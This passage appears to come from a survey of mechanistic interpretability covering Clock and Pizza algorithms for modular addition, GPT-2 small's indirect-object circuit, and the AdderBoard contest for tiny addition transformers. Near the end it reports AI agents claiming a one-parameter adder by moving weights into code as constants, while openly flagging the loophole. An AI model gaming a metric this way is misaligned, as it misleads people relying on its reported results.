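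Interest in the task came from grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get unseen ones right. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered one-layer transformers that had grokked modular addition. They described the procedure the networks used, confirmed it with ablations, and used it to build measures that predict grokking. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this procedure Clock and found that very similar networks often learn a different one, which they named Pizza.

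### Clock adds angles

Both procedures start by placing the numbers on a circle. The embedding of a is approximately

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers 0 to p − 1 go round the circle once, in order, and with k = 5 they go round five times.

Clock adds the two angles, which takes the usual trigonometric identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

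sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The result is the point on the circle that belongs to the right answer, and going past the top of the circle takes care of the remainder. The network compares this point with the point for each candidate c, which gives the score

Q(c) = cos w(a + b − c)

This is 1 for the right answer and less for every other.

For 10 + 3 on an ordinary clock (p = 12, k = 1), the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The score is 1 for the answer 1 and 0.87 for its neighbours, 0 and 2.

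The identities multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Layers of weighted sums and ReLUs can't do this directly, but an attention head can, because it multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the tokens.

### Pizza averages points

If the attention weights are constant, the head can only average its inputs. Pizza works with the average. The midpoint between the two embeddings is

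(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

So the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the total angle. Pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line, and the regions closest to each line look like pizza slices.

The network still has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t, and two ReLUs make an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Applying the formula to the midpoint's coordinates gives an approximation to cos w(a + b). Applying it again with the axes turned by 45° gives sin w(a + b). The score is then

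Q(c) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which depends on how far apart a and b are. The second factor is the Clock score.

Take 10 + 3 again. The midpoint is at (0.25, 0.07), which is 0.26 from the centre at an angle of 15°. Subtracting the absolute values gives 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18, and the turned axes give 0.09. The point (0.18, 0.09) is at an angle of 27°. That is not quite 30°, but 1 is still the nearest number by a wide margin. (Half of 390° is actually 195°, on the opposite side of the circle from 15°, but doubling either angle leads to the same place.)

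The extra factor makes some sums harder than others. The table gives the margin, meaning the right answer's score minus the best wrong answer's, according to the two score formulas:

| Sum (mod 12) | Midpoint's distance from the centre | Clock margin | Pizza margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 0.97 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 0.26 | 0.134 | 0.035 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 0 | 0.134 | 0 |

In the last row, 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so no later layer could distinguish the two pairs, even though their sums are 8 and 10. When p is odd, no two points are exactly opposite, but at p = 59 the factor still falls to 0.027 for the pairs closest to opposite.

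Zhong and colleagues first saw the difference in two networks that add modulo 59, Model A with constant attention and Model B with ordinary attention. In Model A, the scores of right answers depended strongly on a − b, and the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores for each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Both networks used several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues cut the embeddings down to one circle, Model A got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while Model B got all of them. A pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another, so combining several circles can make up for the errors of each one.

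Model A also learned three helper circles at twice the frequency of the main ones, so numbers opposite each other on a main circle nearly coincide on its helper. The helper circles mattered early in training but hardly at all by the end. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the main circles began as lottery tickets in the random starting weights, and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, later pruned the helpers.

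### Wider networks need more attention to learn Clock

The next experiment filled in the space between Model A and Model B. Zhong and colleagues mixed each head's attention matrix M with a matrix J of ones:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

The attention rate α is 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers with random attention rates and random widths between 32 and 512. A network of width d has four heads of size d/4 and 4d hidden units, so changing the width changes several sizes at once. They trained each network on 80% of the pairs for 20,000 passes and kept only those that got every remaining pair right, which most did.

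They sorted the results with two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how the scores respond to small changes in the two embeddings. Pizza's symmetricity is close to 100% because it uses only the average of the two embeddings and so treats them identically. Clock's is lower because it multiplies the two inputs together. Distance irrelevance measures how little the scores of right answers depend on the difference a − b. It is the spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread among all pairs. A low value means the difference explains most of the variation, as it should in Pizza.

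Model A had a symmetricity of 99.37% and an irrelevance of 0.17, and Model B had 33.36% and 0.85.

At a width of 128, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate went up. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that the ordinary layers get more powerful with width, while an attention weight remains a single number. The boundary between the two algorithms was almost straight, but they drew it by logistic regression, which always produces a straight line, so its direction is better evidence than its straightness. The same shift appeared with a smoother activation function in place of ReLU, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and with an equals sign after them.

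This is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand a large network by studying a small one. At some attention rates, a narrow network learns Clock and a wide one learns Pizza, even though they train on the same data and give the same answers. The practical effect might be small, because normal transformers have an attention rate of 1, where Clock predominates across the widths in the experiment. Zhong and colleagues followed the trend to a width of 1,024 and did find a Pizza network with normal attention (symmetricity 99.5%, irrelevance 0.156). But it took them several tries, so the result is better evidence that wide transformers can learn Pizza than that they usually do.

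### Most of the networks had no clean circles

The comparison of Clock with Pizza leaves out most of the networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings. The share was 9.95% for two-layer networks, 11.55% for three-layer networks and 6.08% for four-layer networks. Some of the other embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study.

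These figures are surprisingly low, given that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular embeddings a robust regularity and cites seven earlier studies for it, including "The Clock and the Pizza".

Part of the explanation may be how the networks were counted. Zhong and colleagues scored the embeddings' first four principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, by how closely each followed a single wave. They counted a network as non-circular if its average score was below 99.5%. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) traced the looping curves to plots that pair components of different frequencies. Plotting components of the same frequency together gave circles again.

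That explains the odd pictures but not the count, because the count scores each component separately, and a clean wave gets the top score whatever it is plotted against. A component scores low only if it mixes several waves or isn't a wave. Mixing is quite likely when two frequencies are about equally strong in the embeddings, because the choice of principal components is then nearly arbitrary. So some of the remaining two thirds of networks may have ordinary circles that this measure misses, but it is unclear how many.

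### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues go further and argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract procedure, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. To find 50 + 51 modulo 91, one can add modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. The numbers 50 and 51 are 1 and 2 modulo 7, so their sum leaves remainder 3. They are 11 and 12 modulo 13, which add up to 23, so their sum leaves remainder 10. The numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10.

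A prime such as 59 has no factors to use, but a network can do something similar with waves. A unit with frequency 15 responds almost equally to numbers that are 4 apart, because 4 × 15 = 60, one more than 59. If the answer is 10, units with this frequency raise the score of 10 most, 6 and 14 slightly less, and 2 and 18 less again. McCracken and colleagues call a group of numbers like this an approximate coset. Units with another frequency raise the scores of a different group that also contains 10, so 10 gets the highest total when the network adds the scores together.

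To find out whether networks really do this, they trained transformers and simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers and many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They found that the input to a first-layer unit is nearly always the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, with the same frequency:

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

Here n is the modulus, f is the frequency, and φ and ψ are the unit's phases, which shift the two waves sideways. In networks without attention, replacing the units in every layer with fitted waves kept accuracy at 100% over a large range of settings. In transformers this worked for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b.

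McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that both search a graph breadth-first, one with a linked list and the other with a queue. On their view, both procedures follow the same plan, which is to narrow down the answer with several frequencies, and how the network calculates with each frequency is an implementation detail. In Pylyshyn's terms, the two procedures as Zhong and colleagues describe them are more than weakly equivalent, because they share a plan as well as outputs, whereas a network that had memorised all 3,481 answers would share only the outputs. They are not strongly equivalent, because one multiplies and the other takes absolute values.

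The definition of an approximate coset is also very permissive. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any unit with a wave-shaped response satisfies their main theorem about cosets, so most of the empirical content is the finding that the units respond in waves. The Pizza algorithm can be used to predict which sums will be hard for a network, namely those whose two numbers are nearly opposite on its circles. The more abstract description, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, can't. It may be enough for understanding in general how networks add modulo 59, but predicting a particular network's mistakes requires knowing which version of the algorithm it runs.

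Much of the same group later made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of network don't differ much even in implementation. Suppose that every unit of one frequency has equal phases for its two inputs, so ψ = φ. Writing θ for an input's angle on the circle, the unit's input becomes

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ

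The phase varies from unit to unit, but each unit depends on a and b only through the two sums in brackets. These sums are the coordinates of E_a + E_b, which is twice the midpoint used in Pizza. The inputs to all units of that frequency are therefore points in a flat disc, as in Pizza, whereas in Clock they would be points on a circle.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each type and found that the phases were nearly always equal or close to equal, with both ordinary and constant attention. They also downloaded Model B, the original example of Clock. In the frequency they examined, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in its units' inputs, and the points formed a disc. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

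That is strong evidence against a pure Clock, but their results still contain traces of Clock. In networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer units also carried a wave in a + b, which is the product that Clock needs. By their statistical test, the two types of network still differed very strongly in gradient symmetricity, although the measure couldn't classify every network correctly. Plausibly, both types run mostly Pizza, and ordinary attention adds a varying amount of multiplication. Zhong and colleagues had already seen a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with ordinary attention, but it faded as training went on.

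If so, the boundary in the width experiment separates networks with more multiplication from networks with less. Neither follow-up paper tested this, because both compared only attention rates of 0 and 1. Other groups have said little about the dispute. For example, Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, cite Clock and Pizza as distinct procedures and also cite the unifying account, without choosing between them.

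### One frequency would be enough

The Clock and Pizza formulas use a single circle, which gives the right answer to every sum when p is odd. This makes it possible to build extremely small networks.

Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a network for addition modulo 67 with only five hidden units and 20 adjustable parameters. It reached perfect accuracy, but they had fixed its embeddings on a circle by hand before training, so the count of 20 leaves out the 134 numbers that describe the circle.

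The five units turned out to point in evenly spaced directions, 72° apart. Each unit measures how far E_a + E_b extends in its direction, sets negative values to zero, and pushes the output towards a second direction. The second directions go round the circle twice as fast as the first, so they are 144° apart, and this is what doubles the angle. With ReLU units the result is approximate. If the units squared their inputs instead, it would be exact, apart from a constant factor:

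Q(c) = cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos w(a + b − c)

This is the Pizza formula with the first factor squared. By the same algebra, three evenly spaced squaring units would be enough. Huang and Li prove that a network whose units compute sines needs only two units. Such a network can implement Clock without any multiplication by representing each token's angle as a plain number, adding the two numbers, and using one sine unit and one shifted sine unit to convert the total into a point on the circle.

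A network with a single frequency has a very small margin, however. The closest wrong answers are one step away on the circle, so even in Clock the margin at p = 59 is only

1 − cos(2π/59) ≈ 0.006

The right answer still has the highest score, but only by a small margin, and training rewards confidence as well as accuracy. The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities. For each neighbour to get a hundredth of the right answer's probability, its score would have to be 4.6 lower, so the network would have to multiply all its scores by about 800. That takes large weights, which weight decay penalises.

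Adding frequencies is a much less costly way to widen the margin, because a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. McCracken and colleagues calculated how many a network needs. If it adds up m waves of equal size with randomly chosen frequencies, the margin will exceed δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 11.37/2.45, or about 4.65. Five frequencies therefore give a margin above 0.5 with a probability of at least 90%. The proof relies on approximations, so these numbers are only a guide. The comparison with 0.006 also slightly overstates the larger network's advantage, because five waves together reach a height of 5, while one wave reaches 1. Relative to the maximum height, the margin is still about 18 times as large.

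Well-chosen frequencies work better than random ones, and three can be enough. Model A's main circles had frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Three equal Clock waves with these frequencies have a smallest margin of about 1.06, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are now the numbers 20 places from the right answer instead of its neighbours. Multiplying the scores by a little over 4 would then give the same confidence that requires a factor of 800 with one frequency.

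McCracken and colleagues note that networks can still learn solutions with a single frequency, but that this is rare and happens only at the edge of the range of training settings they searched. So the smallest solution to modular addition is valid, but ordinary training almost never produces it. The pressure towards small weights favours spreading the computation over several frequencies, although one might expect it to favour the smallest solution.

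### What the five-unit network explains

Pearce and colleagues built their tiny network to understand a larger one with 24 hidden units and 3,216 parameters, which they had trained from scratch without fixed circles. They sorted its units by frequency and found four groups, with frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. In each group, the units pointed in evenly spread directions and the output directions went round twice as fast, as in the five-unit network. This pattern would have been much harder to recognise without the small network as a template.

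So the small network was a good guide to what each frequency does, but not to how a larger network combines frequencies to get its answers, because the small network had only one. Each of Model A's circles follows the Pizza formula closely, yet the model got fewer than a third of the sums right with one circle alone. Nothing in training required any one circle to be precise enough to work by itself.

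The number of frequencies also varies widely with the type of network, and studying a minimal network doesn't reveal this. Nanda and colleagues found three to eight in their transformers. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn all ⌊n/2⌋ possible frequencies for modulus n, or 29 when n is 59. McCracken and colleagues report that adding trainable embeddings or more layers reduces this to a handful, but they don't know why. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the version with every frequency as a kind of majority vote, in which the errors of individual units mostly cancel. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also finds that each unit settles on one frequency and that about the same number of units use each frequency.

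Even with the architecture fixed, the training method affects how many frequencies a network needs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) studied addition modulo 31, which has 15 possible frequencies. After standard training, networks needed an average of 6.7 of their strongest input frequencies to recover 95% of their full accuracy, compared with 9.3 after training with a different learning rule. These averages describe the smallest sufficient subsets of trained networks, whereas a network with hand-set weights needs only one frequency.

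Networks of this kind tend to become easier to describe as they get wider. McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each type at each of four sizes, from 512 to about 16,000 hidden units. In the smaller networks, some units had a faint second frequency besides their main one. As the networks got larger, a single wave described the units increasingly well, and the networks generally used somewhat fewer frequencies. This fits the suspicion that narrow networks have to pack together things that wide ones can keep separate.

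## Indirect objects: a two-head transformer beside GPT-2 small

The modular addition networks had only one task to learn, but a language model has to continue all kinds of text, so its mechanism for any one small task sits among mechanisms for many others. In the best-known example of such a task, the model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something.

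In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them, and the average difference in score was 3.56. A simple rule also solves the task. It lists the names so far (John, Mary, John), crosses out any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 heads.

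### The circuit of 26 heads

The table lists the seven classes of heads, roughly in the order information passes through them. A head attends to a word if it gives that word a large attention weight.

| Class of heads | Where they act | What they mostly attend to | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "and", after the first John | the first John | copy information about John one place along |
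| Duplicate token | the second John | the first John | signal that John is repeated, and where |
| Induction | the second John | the "and" after the first John | give the same signal by a longer route |
| S-inhibition | the last word | the second John | turn the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | the last word | Mary | raise Mary's score |
| Negative name mover | the last word | Mary | lower Mary's score |
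| Backup name mover | the last word | varies | replace the name movers if someone removes them |

Wang and colleagues found these heads with a method they call path patching, starting at the output and working backwards. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced what one head sends directly to a chosen destination with what that head produces when the sentence has three unrelated names. A path matters if this replacement shrinks the gap between Mary's score and John's.

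Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the output. Three of them, the name movers, raised the right name's score and gave it an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lowered the score of the name they attended to just as reliably. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong.

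The next step back was to find what makes the name movers attend to Mary. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 strongly affected the name movers' queries, and patching all four shifted the name movers' attention from Mary to the first John. These S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second John, so they must read what earlier heads wrote there. Replacing the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that have the repeated name in a different place did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using sentences with different names in the same places did less than 8% as much. So these early heads mostly pass on a pointer to the position of the first John, not the name.

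An attention head can change a later head's queries, keys or values, which researchers call query, key and value composition. This circuit has all three. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, the previous token heads change the induction heads' keys, and the duplicate token and induction heads change the S-inhibition heads' values.

### What the circuit leaves out

The 26 heads keep 87% of the average score difference when every other head is mean-ablated. The feed-forward layers stay in place. The model can't do the task without them, and Wang and colleagues did not work out what they contribute. A version with about half as many heads comes closer to the full model, missing its score difference by 0.1 instead of 0.46. The larger circuit is still the better explanation, because the full model has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the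 score difference fell by only 5% because eight backup heads took over the copying. A search for the smallest sufficient subnetwork would have discarded these eight.

Even the larger circuit is incomplete. A complete circuit should behave like the model when the same heads are removed from both. This circuit did for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09.

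The three-step rule also makes a prediction that turns out to be wrong. If both names occur twice, crossing out the repeated ones leaves nothing. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested sentences of this kind by mentioning Mary a second time, for example with the words "Mary was happy", between the trip to the store and John's gift of a drink. Going by the average score difference, GPT-2 small still prefers Mary with a probability of about 89%. (On similar sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time.)

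The isolated circuit does better than the full model on these sentences, with an average score difference of 2.72 against 2.12. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. Wang and colleagues' circuit keeps the input to the duplicate token heads only at the second John, because that is where it matters in the original sentences. Mary's repetition is ablated, so the circuit always suppresses John. The circuit therefore succeeds on these sentences partly because of what the experimenters chose to keep, and the full model doesn't solve them this way.

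The circuit also fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes on ordinary sentences. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the 26-head circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a position raised agreement on a new set of errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and hardly affected the correct answers. Some of the restored heads change the name movers' queries or keys according to context. The circuit therefore explains the model's successes well, but it is neat partly because it leaves out whatever makes the model fail.

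### One head adds the names, the other subtracts

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on a version of the task without English sentences. Each sequence has six tokens: a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, a marker written `<MID>`, and the answer. After "John Mary John `<MID>`" the network must predict Mary, and after "John Mary Mary `<MID>`" it must predict John. With six names, there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 sequences. The networks have internal vectors of length 8 and no feed-forward layers.

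A single head in a single layer gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. It had learned that the answer is one of the names in the sequence, but not which one. With two heads in the same layer, accuracy was 100%. The extra head added no parameters, because each head works with vectors of length 4 instead of 8, so the attention weights number 256 either way. (Adhikari suggests that one head cannot both identify the right name and copy it. That is an inference from failed training and not a proof that no setting of the weights would work.)

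Adhikari split the final vector into the contributions of the two heads and compared each with the directions for the right name plus the wrong name, and for the right name minus the wrong name. One head mostly contributes the sum and the other mostly the difference. In idealised numbers, for "John Mary John":

| | Mary | John | Each other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing head | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Contrast head | +1 | −1 | 0 |
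| Total | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The real contributions are less tidy. The contrast head's output also has a component along the sum direction, for example.

The contrast head's signs are harder to explain than the sum. In a one-layer network, the head can't get them right by detecting a repeated name. Every sequence has the same `<MID>` marker in the same place, so the query there never changes, and an earlier token's attention score is one number for its name plus another for its position. The head therefore divides its attention between the first two tokens in the same ratio for "John Mary John" and "John Mary Mary".

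Yet Adhikari reports that the contrast head attends to the repeated name in its later position and to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. This can be true on average over many pairs of names, but not for every pair. A fixed ranking of the six names is one way to produce such an average. Suppose that the head attends to the higher-ranked name, in its later position if it occurs twice, and that Mary ranks above John. The head then attends to the last name after "John Mary Mary" and to the second after "John Mary John", so the position it attends to shows whether the higher-ranked name is the repeated one. The vector for the last name's position could then favour lower-ranked names, and the vectors for the earlier positions could favour higher-ranked ones, while the summing head rules out the four absent names. Attention maps for individual pairs would show whether the network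 does this. If it does, its method is quite unlike GPT-2 small's and would be hard to extend from six names to thousands.

Such a scheme works because attention weights must sum to one, so more attention to one token means less for the others. Buck Shlegeris, whom Adhikari cites, argued in 2023 that this competition lets one-layer transformers do more than add up independent rules of the form "if X came earlier and the current token is Y, raise the score of Z". In his example, a network must complete ACQ with T, ADQ with F, BCQ with F and BDQ with T. Neither of the first two letters predicts the answer by itself, so no sum of such rules works, but two attention heads can solve the task. One attends to B and outputs nothing if B is present, and otherwise attends to C or D and outputs T for C or F for D. The other handles the sequences that start with B in the same way, with T and F swapped.

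### Two layers with one head each

Adhikari also trained a two-layer network with one head per layer, which solved the task. In the first layer, the repeated name's position gathers information from the names before it. The second layer's head, at `<MID>`, then attends mainly to that position. This head can also use a different query for each sequence, because the first layer has brought information about the names to `<MID>`.

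To see which kind of composition mattered, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second layer's queries, values or keys. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Adhikari describes the layers as composing "primarily through query-key interactions", which doesn't quite fit these results. The 2025 abstract has "query-value", which fits better.

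After these drops, the network answers 0, 4 and 44 of the 60 sequences correctly. Guessing between the two names would get about 30 right, so removing query or value composition must do more than take information away. Subtracting the whole output is a form of zero ablation, and it gives the second layer inputs that never occurred in training. The experiment is good evidence that the network relies on both queries and values, but the 7-point difference between them probably means little.

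The mechanism thus depends on whether someone shrinks the number of layers or the number of heads per layer. In the one-layer network, two heads work in parallel and the network adds their outputs, whereas in the two-layer network, the second head uses the first head's output. The two-layer network has twice as many attention weights because its heads use the full vector length, but it is more like GPT-2 small, where information about the repetition also collects at the repeated name before a later head fetches it. *Interpretability in the Wild* provides evidence for that route, as does *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which reports that removing a small part of GPT-2 small's activity at the repeated name reduced its performance to 0.52, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In five other language models, a comparable removal left performance at 0.76 to 0.88, and the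 experimenters also had to remove information at the last word.

### Other tasks or an easier task?

Adhikari argues that the circuits in large pretrained models "may be overly complex due to multi-task pressures". On this view, GPT-2 small needs so many heads for this task because those heads also have to serve other purposes, and a network trained only on this task shows how simple the task is.

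There is good evidence that the heads are shared between tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found a similar circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and compared it with the circuit for answering questions about colours, such as what colour the pencil is, given a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same for both tasks. The inhibition heads were also active on the colour questions, where they slightly hurt performance. We would not expect such a compromise in a network that had learned only one of the tasks.

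But sharing does not show that the circuit would be smaller without the other tasks. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small further on indirect object sentences alone. The circuit grew from 1.92% of the model after one pass through the data to 2.68% after 100, and the new heads had the same functions as the old ones. Even the negative name movers got stronger. This is only weak evidence against the multi-task explanation, because training started from a finished circuit and may have put little pressure on the model to remove it.

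Circuits also vary in size when the other tasks stay the same. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last word with their outputs for a sentence with a different answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch to that other answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three, and five models with the same architecture needed two each. Among ten training runs of another language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random seed, two runs needed one head, four needed two and three needed three. The smallest set found in the last run had five. Multi-task pressure can't explain these differences, since all ten runs had the same training data. (The counts are not comparable with Adhikari's two heads, because the rest of the model stays intact and does most of the work.)

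The other explanation for the small circuit is that Adhikari's task is much easier. The fourth token is the wrong answer in every sequence, so one head could add the names in positions two and three, and the other could subtract the name in position four. John would get 1 − 1 = 0 and Mary would get 1, and the network would not have to detect a repetition. The trained network's attention is more complicated than this, but this kind of solution is possible only because the positions are fixed.

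Without positions, adding and subtracting scores is not enough to pick the right name. Suppose each occurrence of a name adds *a* to its own score and *b* to every other name's score. After "John Mary John", Mary has a + 2b, John has 2a + b, and each absent name has 3b. Mary beats John only if b is greater than a, but beats the absent names only if a is greater than b. When Adhikari trained the two-head network without position information, accuracy was about 70%, which is better than guessing between the two names, presumably because of the competition for attention. The full network evidently depends heavily on position. GPT-2 small uses position too, but it has to work when names appear in different places.

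Every training batch also contained all 60 sequences, with none held out for testing. The 100% accuracy therefore shows that the network can fit these sequences, but not that it has learned a rule that would work on new ones. A network with several hundred parameters could partly memorise 60 answers. Adhikari acknowledges that longer sequences or more varied syntax might require a mechanism like the one in GPT-2 small.

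Separating the two explanations would require changing the difficulty and the number of tasks independently. One experiment would train a network of GPT-2 small's shape from scratch on indirect object sentences alone, with varied wording and thousands of names, and test it on names and templates it had never seen. If path patching found only a few heads, the other tasks would be the likely reason for GPT-2 small's large circuit. If the network also developed duplicate detection, inhibition and copying in separate layers, the difficulty of the sentences would be enough to explain them. A second experiment would keep Adhikari's 60 sequences and add other copying tasks to the training data, to see whether the network still learns the two-head solution. Both experiments would need many random seeds, because the Pythia runs, which differed only in their seed, ranged from one head to five.

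## Ten-digit addition: tiny adders and large language models

Adhikari's two-head network may have memorised some of its 60 sequences. But a network with a few dozen parameters cannot add ten-digit numbers by memorising the answers, because there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of numbers and it could store almost none of them. In 2026 this task became the subject of a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can do it. The contest ranks trained and hand-set networks separately, so it gives two of the three kinds of minimum for a single task. Several groups have also studied how large language models add.

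### The AdderBoard challenge

The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos used the same prompt to ask two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the challenge to everyone under the name AdderBoard. By April 2026, the smallest trained network on the board had 62 parameters, and the smallest network with parameters set by hand had 10.

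An entry must use self-attention and write the answer one token at a time, with each new token fed back as input. The code that runs the network must be generic, so it can't line up the digits or track the carry. Entrants may choose how to write the numbers, for example with the last digit first. The test consists of 10,000 random sums and ten edge cases, including the longest possible carries.

A network could meet the 99% threshold even if it failed on every sum with a long carry, because such sums are rare. A carry travels past a column only if the two digits there add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten. A carry passes through three or more such columns in a row in about 0.3% of random ten-digit sums, and through four or more in only about three of the 10,000 random sums in the test. Most of the top entries score 100%, but the ten edge cases provide most of the test of long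 carries.

The records have fallen further since April. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right. The April board listed Zarechnev's earlier version, which had 67. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system of AI agents for research problems. In October 2026, one of the agents took eight minutes to build a hand-set adder with five parameters that also got every sum right. Ganesan submitted it to the board, where the previous best was 10, or 6 by a disputed count.

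### What counts as a parameter

AdderBoard counts a parameter once, even if the network uses it in several places. It doesn't count position codes, the vectors that mark where each token stands, if they come from a fixed formula. These two rules account for 14 of the last 17 parameters that Zarechnev removed. Using one matrix in a third place removed ten from the count, and replacing learned position codes with a formula removed four.

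The essay *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* gives several parameter counts for one transformer with hand-set weights. The count is 95 if every nonzero entry is included and 36 if identity matrices are left out. Reusing part of the embeddings would lower the count to 28, mixing two standard kinds of position code would lower it to about 22, and leaving out the embeddings would lower it to about 12.

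A separate contest by the investment firm Paradigm counts parameters more strictly. According to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, frozen parameters count, as do most other numbers stored with the network. MicroAdder's fixed position codes might therefore count, depending on how its program stores them.

When asked in a later session for fewer than five parameters, Ganesan's agents reported a one-parameter adder within a few minutes. They had used an obvious loophole, moving the other four weights into the program as constants, and they openly listed this as a risk for reviewers. Ganesan's stricter count brought the total back to five, but even that count leaves out design choices such as the period of the position code, which is 11 because each number takes up 11 places. A designer can always move some information from the parameters into the design, so comparing counts across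 very different designs isn't very informative.

### Reading the carry from the last digit

The five-parameter adder shows how such a small network can handle a long carry. It has one layer with two attention heads and writes the answer from the last digit to the first. Digits in the same column of the two inputs and the answer have the same position code.

The first head averages the two digits in the current column, and a gain of 2 turns the average into their sum. The second head outputs (s − o)/3, where s is the sum of the previous column's two digits and o is the answer digit the network has just written for that column.

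This difference is enough to recover the carry. If a carry c (0 or 1) came into that column and a carry c′ went out, then s + c = o + 10c′, so

s − o = 10c′ − c

It is 9 or 10 if a carry went out, and 0 or −1 if not. Dividing by three gives at least 3 or at most 0, and a steep sigmoid, a function that switches from 0 to 1, separates the two cases at 1.5. The network then scores each candidate digit k by

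cos(36° · (current sum + carry − k))

This is the Clock score from modular addition with a modulus of 10, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 10 from a total such as 13.

The longest carry occurs in 9,999,999,999 + 1:

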